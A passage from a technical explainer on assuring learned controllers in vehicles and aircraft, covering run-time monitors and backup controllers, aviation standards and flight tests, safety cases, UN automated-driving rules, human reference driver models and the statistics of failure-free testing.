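The proofs described so far cover simulated systems with at most ten state variables. Advocates of run-time assurance try to avoid proving anything about the learned controller. They add a monitor and a backup controller, both simple enough to verify. The monitor switches control to the backup just before the machine would enter a state from which the backup could not rescue it. If the switch always happens in time, the machine stays safe whatever the learned controller does, so engineers need not verify the learned controller as rigorously as the monitor and backup.

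Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned part may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture around it to keep that behavior from affecting safety. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the verification gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller.

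### The Simplex architecture

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and is unrelated to the simplex method for linear inequalities. Before the machine enters service, engineers work out its safe set, the states from which the backup controller can avoid harm indefinitely. As in the barrier-function example, this set excludes states in which a car has not hit anything but no longer has room to stop.

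Many times a second, the system then goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller computes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that this command would lead to by the next check.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it is not, the switch passes on the backup controller's command instead.

If the model is right, a machine that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The monitor accepts only commands that lead to another safe state, and when it rejects a command, the backup keeps the machine in the set by definition. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so it holds for a badly trained network or even a sabotaged one.

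Engineers can describe the safe set of a simple machine with a formula. If the machine is complicated, the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check to test whether it ends in a state known to be safe. The manoeuvre might be stopping a car, circling an aircraft at a safe height, or putting a spacecraft into a safe orbit. Simulation saves a lot of analysis beforehand, but the forecast becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

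The designer also has to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers. This is called chattering, and it can wear out the actuators. The designer can instead leave the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

### When the monitor has to take over

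Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and the backup controller can brake with deceleration b. Up to τ seconds may pass between a successful check and full braking. This delay includes the wait for the next check, sensing and computing time, and the time the brakes take to build up force.

The learned controller might do the worst possible thing during the delay, which is to accelerate as hard as the car can, at a rate a. The car then covers a distance of vτ + aτ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aτ. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + aτ)²/2b. The monitor can therefore leave the learned controller in charge only while

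d > vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/2b + m

where m is a margin for errors in the measurements.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and a deceleration of 5, the three distances are 10, 0.4 and 46.2 metres. The monitor has to intervene at 56.6 metres plus the margin. With no delay, 40 metres would be enough. The table shows how the distance, without the margin, changes with speed and grip.

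| Speed | Dry road (b = 5 m/s²) | Wet road (b = 3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 18.6 m | 27.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 56.6 m | 87.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 114.6 m | 180.8 m |

If the monitor uses the dry-road figure on a wet road, the car in this worst case hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h, even if the monitor's code is flawless. Always assuming a wet road avoids this, but the car then brakes much too early on dry roads.

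### Changing the command as little as possible

The Simplex switch either leaves the learned controller's command alone or replaces it completely. A barrier-function filter instead changes the command at each step only as much as needed to satisfy a barrier condition. This is the same kind of condition used in the previous section's proofs, but the filter applies it while the machine is running.

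For the braking car, with h = d − v²/2b metres to spare and no delay, that condition becomes

braking ≥ b(1 − γh/v)

At 20 metres per second, with b = 5 and γ = 0.5, the filter lets the car accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared when the obstacle is 100 metres away. At 80 metres it allows no acceleration, at 60 it requires half braking, and at 40 it requires full braking. A Simplex switch with no delay would not intervene until 40 metres, and would then brake fully. The filter is gentler but starts to restrict the learned controller much earlier. A larger γ would delay the restriction and make it more abrupt.

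When there are several commands, such as steering and braking, a filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the closest safe combination. This takes more computing than a switch, and the engineers must show that a solution always exists. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate chattering, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the problems with filters and favours Simplex where computing power is limited. Whether a filter chatters probably depends on how it is tuned.

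### The aviation standard

ASTM, an American standards organisation, published a standard for run-time assurance on drones in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or a car component whose source code the aircraft maker cannot get.

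The developer surrounds this function with four components. An input manager rejects impossible or inconsistent data, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, one or more recovery functions supply alternative commands, and a switch selects which command reaches the aircraft. These components need the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, so the developer does the demanding assurance work on them rather than on the network.

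ASTM also requires the developer to determine the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works only in daylight and the recovery function only in light winds, the coverage is daylight with light winds, and the developer may not rely on the system in other conditions. The developer must also measure every delay from the sensor to the completed recovery, which corresponds to τ in the car example.

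The developer sets two limits around the aircraft's normal behaviour, an inner threshold that triggers recovery and an outer bound that the aircraft must never cross. After recovery starts, the aircraft may return inside the threshold and resume normal operation, or stay safely between the two limits under the recovery function. If it crosses the outer bound, the run-time assurance has failed.

ASTM's worked example is a system that prevents aircraft from crashing into the ground, in which the unassured function is the human pilot. A footnote describes the pilot's licence as "a form of pedigree" that does not fully address the ways people fail. Licensed pilots can still fly with a monitor, and a licensed network could too.

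### What the flights found

The US Air Force has used such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS takes over and flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

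The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out when a recovery would feel like interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then decided to count a recovery as nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. Pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so.

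This reluctance to intervene makes sense with a competent pilot, but much less with an unverified network. Auto GCAS does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which leaves an alert pilot in control but would also leave a faulty network in control. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a reliability of 98%. If that means the system would miss two dives in a hundred, a learned controller that dived at the ground once in 10,000 hours would crash once in 500,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion. The F-16 record is good evidence that an automatic takeover can save lives, but a monitor for a learned controller would need to be far more dependable.

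A learned controller has also flown a full-size fighter, the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that software can fly it. In September 2023, after test flights that began the previous December, the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a human-flown F-16, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The software had taught itself to dogfight, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, counted 21 flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A had an off switch but never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. The absence of takeovers is encouraging about the learned controller,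 but it gives little evidence of how well a takeover would have worked.

In September 2024, another team tested the opposite arrangement on the same aircraft, with an automatic safeguard and a human pilot who tried to defeat it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a relative of the barrier filter that blends the pilot's command with a backup command:

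command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The computer continually simulates this turn to find how much room it would leave before the aircraft reached a limit. The weight λ is close to 0 when there is plenty of room and rises to 1 when there is none.

In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot repeatedly flew toward an altitude floor, an altitude ceiling and an invisible wall, sometimes toward two at once. The aircraft never crossed these boundaries, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had capped the command at 4 g because the aircraft in their simplified model never overshoots a command, but the real aircraft does. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Giving the backup more authority would reduce the bobbing, but the team had wanted the pilot to keep some control. Near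 the floor, the system intervened earlier than necessary.

These were developmental flights, which help engineers improve a system but are not intended to show that it meets rigorous safety requirements (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Researchers have also begun combining learned controllers with safeguards on a smaller scale. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones to demonstrate neural controllers for inspecting a spacecraft, with run-time assurance enforcing limits on position and speed.

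### Checking a certificate during operation

Run-time checks can also help when engineers have a certificate but cannot finish proving it. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) take a neural network that is supposed to be a barrier function and check it while the machine operates, only for states the machine could reach within the next few seconds.

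At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the machine could reach during that step, given the limits on its commands. It doesn't need access to the controller. If the region contains no unsafe states, the machine can carry on. Otherwise the monitor finds the nearby part of the certificate's boundary and checks the barrier condition there, one piece at a time. Every ReLU is linear within each piece, so the check only involves linear inequalities. If a check fails, the monitor raises a warning that can trigger a fail-safe.

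The test used a simulated satellite approaching another while staying within a permitted zone. The system has six state variables, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The warnings from 323 approaches with random starting states were compared with the results of a full verification done in advance.

| Certificate network | Full verification in advance | Approaches with a warning, looking 4 seconds ahead | Looking 20 seconds ahead |
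|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, after 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The third row gives the most useful result, because the monitor found faults in a certificate for which full verification was inconclusive. The checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, but the guarantee requires every check to finish within the 100-millisecond step. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may slow near the boundary, where there are more pieces to examine. A fail-safe may also come too late if the satellite is already about to leave the safe set.

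A warning also doesn't mean that the satellite was about to leave its zone, since the region includes states it could reach only through commands the controller would never give. With the largest network, a fail-safe triggered by every 20-second warning would interrupt more than half the approaches. For now, the method may be most useful before deployment, as a quick way to find faults in a certificate and retrain it.

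### When the monitor has the same blind spot

All these methods assume that the monitor has correct information about the machine and its surroundings. In the car example, it needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the same camera network that the learned controller uses, and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will find no obstacle and leave the learned controller in charge.

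Even a small overlap between the controller's failures and the monitor's can make the system much less safe. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one mistake in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the car is in danger once in a million hours. But if a tenth of the mistakes come from perception errors that also blind the monitor, the car is in danger at least once in 10,000 hours. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, so its flights can't show how common such errors are.

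ASTM addresses this by letting only checked data reach the monitor and the recovery function. The checks catch a broken sensor, but they can miss a false report of an empty road, which is plausible and may stay consistent from one image to the next. A better approach is to give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar that detects anything solid ahead. The radar would detect a wall or a stopped lorry, but it would not show that a traffic light is red or that a child behind a parked car is about to run out. Confinement is strongest where a simple instrument can measure the danger, as with altitude, speed or pressure.

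### When there is nowhere safe to go

Stopping is a good fallback for a delivery robot, but it can cause a crash on a motorway. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared to avoid something in its lane. A driver one second behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, will run into it at a relative speed of 27 km/h. The monitor's switching condition covers only the obstacle ahead, so the car could satisfy it and still cause this collision.

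Taft (2017), in *Where the software meets the road*, argued that a run-time monitor may be the only way to certify cars that rely on machine learning. But he also observed that bad sensor data has misled aviation software with catastrophic results, and that expert pilots have sometimes prevented deaths. A driverless car may have no expert to take over.

Advocates can reply that a properly designed monitor would never let the car get into this position. If the fallback is to pull onto the hard shoulder, the monitor must keep a path to the shoulder open at all times, and the car may not use roads without a shoulder. The argument is sound, but this restriction can shrink the operating domain until the car is no longer useful.

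A more flexible reply is that the backup need not be simple. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified planner proposes escape routes and a verified checker accepts or rejects them. If the planner fails to find a new route, the machine follows the last one the checker accepted. In traffic, though, the checker has to predict what other drivers will do. If it allows for everything they could physically do, it may reject every route on a busy road, but if it assumes they will behave reasonably, the guarantee depends on their doing so.

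### Needless interventions, and how good the controller must still be

A monitor that checks a car's controller ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours. If real emergencies arise once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 needless interventions for each necessary one, and some of the needless ones may cause collisions. Designers can reduce false alarms by intervening later or requiring several alarms in a row, but both use up time that the backup controller may need. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors can reopen unnecessarily with little harm, whereas failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious.

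The number of interventions also depends on the learned controller, which is one reason ASTM tells developers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor design. Suppose the monitor and backup fail once in every 100,000 times they are needed. If the learned controller needs them once an hour, the whole system fails about once in 100,000 hours. If it needs them only once in 1,000 hours, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. The learned controller therefore still has to be reasonably good, but an examiner could measure a rate of once in 1,000 hours in a simulator or on a test track.

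## The case for a reasoned safety argument, with a careful human driver as the standard

Tests, development records, proofs and monitors each leave gaps, so advocates of safety cases conclude that no single kind of evidence is enough. They want the developer to argue in writing that the whole system is safe, support each step of the argument with whatever evidence suits it, and submit the argument to assessors who look for flaws.

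The method is older than learned controllers. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case from the operator of every offshore installation. The dependability cases in Tate and colleagues' licensing scheme are much the same.

### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a university campus at up to 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather. Its main claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on its route. It argues that the shuttle will stop before reaching a pedestrian if three narrower claims are true.

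| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shuttle detects any pedestrian in its path from at least 15 metres away | 10,000 staged encounters, in which the camera network missed 10 people and a separate laser scanner detected all 10 |
| It stops within 8 metres of detecting someone | Brake tests with the cabin full and empty |
| It never runs in rain or darkness | Tests of the sensors that keep it parked |

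An assessor might first challenge the evidence. If everyone in the staged encounters was an adult, the results are a poor guide to how well the shuttle detects small children. The company can answer this with more tests.

An objection to the argument is more serious. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 4 metres ahead. Nobody was visible at 15 metres, so the shuttle could hit the child even if all three claims are true. Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater, and more tests of the same three claims would not answer it. The company could instead limit the shuttle to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it would then stop in about 2.7 metres. The safety case would need a fourth claim, with its own evidence, that the shuttle always slows down beside parked vehicles.

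A child could still step out 2 metres ahead of the car. The company therefore has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires a standard of acceptable risk.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

The American safety organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, in 2020. Koopman, the critic of driving tests for machines, wrote the original draft. The standard lists the subjects that a safety case has to address, with many prompts about things developers tend to forget, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no tests.

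UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in service. One indicator might be how often the shuttle first detects a pedestrian at less than 15 metres despite a clear view. If that happens more often than the safety case allows, the claim is false and the company has to revise the case, even if nobody has been hurt.

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, deals with the learned part alone. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021, mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It has six stages, and at each one the developer fills in a template argument that becomes part of the safety case for the whole vehicle. For the shuttle's camera network, the stages might go like this:

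1. The developer takes a safety requirement from the analysis of the whole vehicle, such as detecting pedestrians at 15 metres.
2. Engineers turn it into requirements that they can test on a network, such as finding 99.9% of the people who are at least 40 pixels tall in the image.
3. They collect data and justify its quality.
4. They train the network and record the reasons for their choices.
5. They verify it on data that the training team has not seen.
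6. They install it in the shuttle and test it there, including its response to a dirty lens or an image from outside the operating domain.

The middle stages resemble learning assurance in aviation. AMLAS adds an explicit link from each piece of evidence to a hazard, so an assessor can ask why 99.9% is enough or what happens to people who appear only 30 pixels tall. The second stage is probably the weakest, because nobody can show that a requirement about pixels and percentages captures everything that matters about recognising people.

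The stages also depend on the network having an output, such as a detected pedestrian, that engineers can check by itself. Some developers now use one network for the entire task, from camera image to driving decision. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) records that Japan asked UN regulators in October 2026 to consider whether such "end-to-end" systems need their own provisions. Japan was concerned that investigators can't easily see how these systems reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. A developer can still make claims about how the whole vehicle behaves, but an argument divided into detecting, deciding and braking no longer matches the parts of the system.

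### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on automated driving, which are built around the safety case. It adopted the same requirements under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the European Union and Japan, recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada but does not provide for mutual recognition.

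The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operating domain, including those that let the driver look away but may ask the driver to take over again. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), both by lawyers who analysed the drafts, describe these main requirements:

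- The manufacturer runs a safety management system that covers development, production and use, and auditors check it periodically.
- The manufacturer writes a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, to show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk in its operating domain.
- The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible.
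- After deployment, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports safety-relevant events to the authorities. A recorder in each vehicle stores the data.
- The system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.

An authority or its designated assessor reviews the safety case and may ask for demonstrations or more tests. The rules do not require a specific crash rate. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

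Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026), in its formal notice of 30 July, still called the regulation a draft and gave members six months to object. Blocking it would take 13 of the 62 members that CTV News counted. This seems unlikely, since more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. Some reports had the wrong date, including UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which gave an expected wait of "roughly one month".

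As of early December 2026, no authority can yet approve a car under Regulation No. 185. The global technical regulation has existed since the June vote, but it binds nobody until a country writes it into national law.

### Turning a careful driver into a test

The UN standard is stricter than "better than the average driver". Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all kilometres and crash once per million kilometres, while drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers cover the other 10% and crash 11 times per million. The average is then two crashes per million. An automated car with a rate of 1.5 would beat the average but crash 50% more often than a careful driver.

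To grade simulated journeys automatically, as in Tate and colleagues' licensing scheme, engineers need a definition of careful driving that a computer can apply. They can supply one in two main ways.

One way to set the standard is with a reference driver. An engineer simulates a dangerous situation twice, first with the automated system driving and then with a mathematical model of a careful human driver. If the model avoids the crash and the system does not, the system has not met the standard. The reference can also be data on real drivers, excluding careless ones.

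The other way is to write down how a careful driver behaves and check whether the system does the same. One rule might be to stay far enough behind the car in front to stop if it brakes hard. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the car in front can brake at 7 metres per second squared, and the automated car brakes at 5 after a delay of half a second, the gap has to be at least

30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 5) − 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 41 metres

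An assessor can check this rule against every second of recorded driving without a theory of human reaction times. But a car could obey every rule on the list and still meet a situation that none of them covers. Engineers can test a reference driver in any situation they can simulate, though the reliability of the result depends on the quality of the model.

The UN is preparing a guidance document to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed wording that would allow either approach or a combination, without presuming that any of these is better. The manufacturer would have to explain how it defines a competent and careful driver, allow for national differences, and select and process any data on human drivers appropriately. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs'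 *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Two model drivers and 38 near-crashes

UN rules have included reference drivers for several years. Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains two models of a competent and careful driver. Manufacturers and authorities can use them to decide which crashes a human could have prevented. Until recently, nobody had published a comparison of these models with human drivers in real emergencies.

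*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) made that comparison for cut-ins, in which a slower car in the next lane suddenly moves in front. Both models can brake but not steer.

Model 1 simulates a driver who reacts according to fixed thresholds. The driver starts to perceive a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to reach the brake, and brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop.

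Model 2 predicts the paths of both cars, then brakes in proportion to the danger. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly dangerous instead of only safe or unsafe. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared for a possible risk and up to 6 for an imminent one.

The near-crashes came from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. A search of its database returned 685 sudden cut-ins, only three of which were crashes. Olleja and colleagues built on an earlier project that had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51. Its exclusions included cases in which the driver was distracted, steered instead of braking, or was never in much danger. Poor video and unclear braking ruled out 13 more, leaving 38.

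For each of these, the researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video, frame by frame. They then removed the human driver's reaction, so that from the moment the driver had begun to brake, the simulated car kept its speed while the other car repeated its original movements. They ran this version once with each model and once with no driver reaction. Without a reaction, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

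| | Human drivers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking | – | 0.5 seconds later than the human | 0.7 seconds earlier than the human |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked. It crashed in three of the 24 cases that needed a reaction, or 13%. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model does not use sideways speed, so its delay is the same for a slow drift and a violent swerve. If a car 1.8 metres wide is in a lane 3.5 metres wide, its side is still about half a metre from the line when model 1 first detects it. By the end of the model's delay, the car is 10 centimetres over the line if it moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and 1.25 metres over at 1.5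 metres per second.

Model 2 had the opposite fault. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five. In one case it braked for a car two lanes away. An earlier study of ordinary motorway driving also found that model 2 often reacts to cars that never leave their lanes.

Olleja and colleagues think their volunteers were about average drivers or somewhat worse. Two-thirds of those in the 38 cases were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the United States, and younger drivers tend to be slower to notice hazards. The database also selected for hard braking, so it probably missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed down gently. If Olleja and colleagues are right, a competent and careful driver would have braked earlier than the volunteers did, which makes model 1's late braking look worse and some of model 2's early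 braking look reasonable.

The sample favoured the drivers because it contains only near-crashes, so they could not have crashed, although with three crashes in 685 events this can't have mattered much. Excluding distracted drivers also favoured them, but it suits a comparison with a careful driver. The small sample is a greater limitation, since three crashes in 24 cases that needed a reaction are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 32%. The study also didn't test the other two situations that the models cover, in which a car ahead brakes or changes lanes to reveal a slower one.

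Even so, the results show that the choice of model can decide whether a system passes. If an automated car crashed in one of the three cases where model 1 crashed, an assessor using model 1 would call the crash unpreventable, even though the original driver avoided it. An assessor using model 2 would call it preventable. An oversensitive model can also be unfair to the manufacturer. If the other car wobbles in its lane and swerves a second later, model 2 may avoid a crash only because it had already braked for the wobble, which a careful person would have ignored.

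Olleja and colleagues suggest improving reference driver models by adding a measure of urgency, such as sideways speed, and checking the models against both near-crashes and crashes. Their evidence is good enough to rule out model 1, in its present form, as the only benchmark for cut-ins.

### Approval in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union requires an authority to approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended this requirement to fully automated vehicles used for transport within a defined area, transport along a fixed route, or automated parking. Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology.

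Unlike the UN, the Commission suggests a numerical target. A footnote to the regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. Manufacturers can use other measures if they can justify them. The robotaxi fleets of China and the United States reached about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News. If a fleet of that size worked 12 hours a day, it would drive about 35 million hours a year, and the target would allow three or four deaths. A total like this is easy to compare with human driving, but a lower risk to passengers could offset a higher risk to pedestrians.

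In March 2026 the Commission amended the regulation to lift the limit on manufacturers' sales of vehicles with automated parking (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026) and to add safety requirements for that use. Inside Global Tech expects Regulation No. 185 to become part of EU law soon after its adoption.

Britain wrote the human standard into law in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the government authorises self-driving vehicles by reference to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. A named company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a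 driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. In 2025 the government planned to allow commercial pilot schemes from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal standard covers automated driving. States may require permits, but a company doesn't have to show a safety case to any federal authority before it deploys a car. The US voted for the global technical regulation in June, though Sidley had predicted in March that the country would almost certainly not copy the text into American law. On 31 July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began consulting on new voluntary guidance,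 which may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period is due to close in July 2027.

### Is the human standard too vague?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported the UN vote but objected to much of the text. It told NHTSA that the rules define neither the competent and careful driver nor how to show that a car matches one. Federal vehicle standards have to be objective and testable, so a manufacturer can't certify its own car against an undefined driver. The Alliance also objected to a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no human or automated driver can guarantee that.

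The results for the two model drivers support the complaint about vagueness. The Alliance's remedy is less convincing. It would rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, which it considers more workable. But someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable, and the European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. This definition still makes the comparison with human drivers, but it doesn't require those drivers to be careful.

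Advocates of safety cases can reply that a precise standard may be worse than a vague one if it measures the wrong thing. Model 1 is precise, but a manufacturer could tune a car to match it and produce one that brakes half a second later than ordinary people do. Under an open standard, the manufacturer has to defend its choice of benchmark, and an assessor who knows about the 38 near-crashes can reject it. This reply is sound only if the assessor is well informed and free to reject the benchmark.

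### Developers who write their own argument

People who write a safety case set out to show that the system is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. This is confirmation bias, which Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made a central criticism of safety cases. She would rather have engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe.

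In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case, with an outside company as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. He found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years, and that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

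Modern methods try to counter this bias by making the search for flaws part of the process. UL 4600's prompts require authors to consider hazards they did not think of themselves, and a developer can pay a separate team to write defeaters. The UN rules add audits and an independent review, and they allow the authority to run its own tests. After approval, safety performance indicators can expose a false claim before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission reported a test of such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which GlobalAutoRegs also records. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the more dangerous of the two about 88% of the time. This is useful for spotting trends across a fleet, but far too crude to confirm that a safety case is right.

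The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so formal independence is not enough. The Alliance notes that the draft UN rules did not settle whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications are needed, or who is responsible if an approved system turns out to be dangerous. It would like to allow reviewers from a separate part of the company, partly to protect trade secrets. Such reviewers may be able to find technical mistakes, but they would find it hard to reject a whole argument when their employer loses money with every week of delay.

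The Alliance also says that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules call for, and it uses this to argue against approval before deployment. The same lack of capacity could equally be a reason to delay deployment until assessors are ready, particularly under the 1958 agreement, where one country's approval opens the markets of all the others. A manufacturer with a weak safety case could take it to the least experienced authority.

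Shared evidence would make an assessor less dependent on the developer. If authorities held their own records of dangerous situations and how careful drivers handled them, they could test every system on cases its manufacturer had not chosen. The UN working party on automated vehicles took a small step in this direction in September 2026 by setting up a task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios.

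## How much safety failure-free testing can show

Safety cases and licence applications tend to rely on a long run of tests or journeys without an accident. How much such a run proves can largely be calculated, and it is usually less than the number of hours or miles suggests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a learned controller fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

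e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

If a cargo drone's controller lands inside the marked strip 3,000 times in a row, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. One failure in the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

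The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, at least 95% of such tests would have exposed a failure. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

For the aircraft limits, the rule gives these amounts of testing without a single failure:

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running day and night | 1,000 units |
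|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
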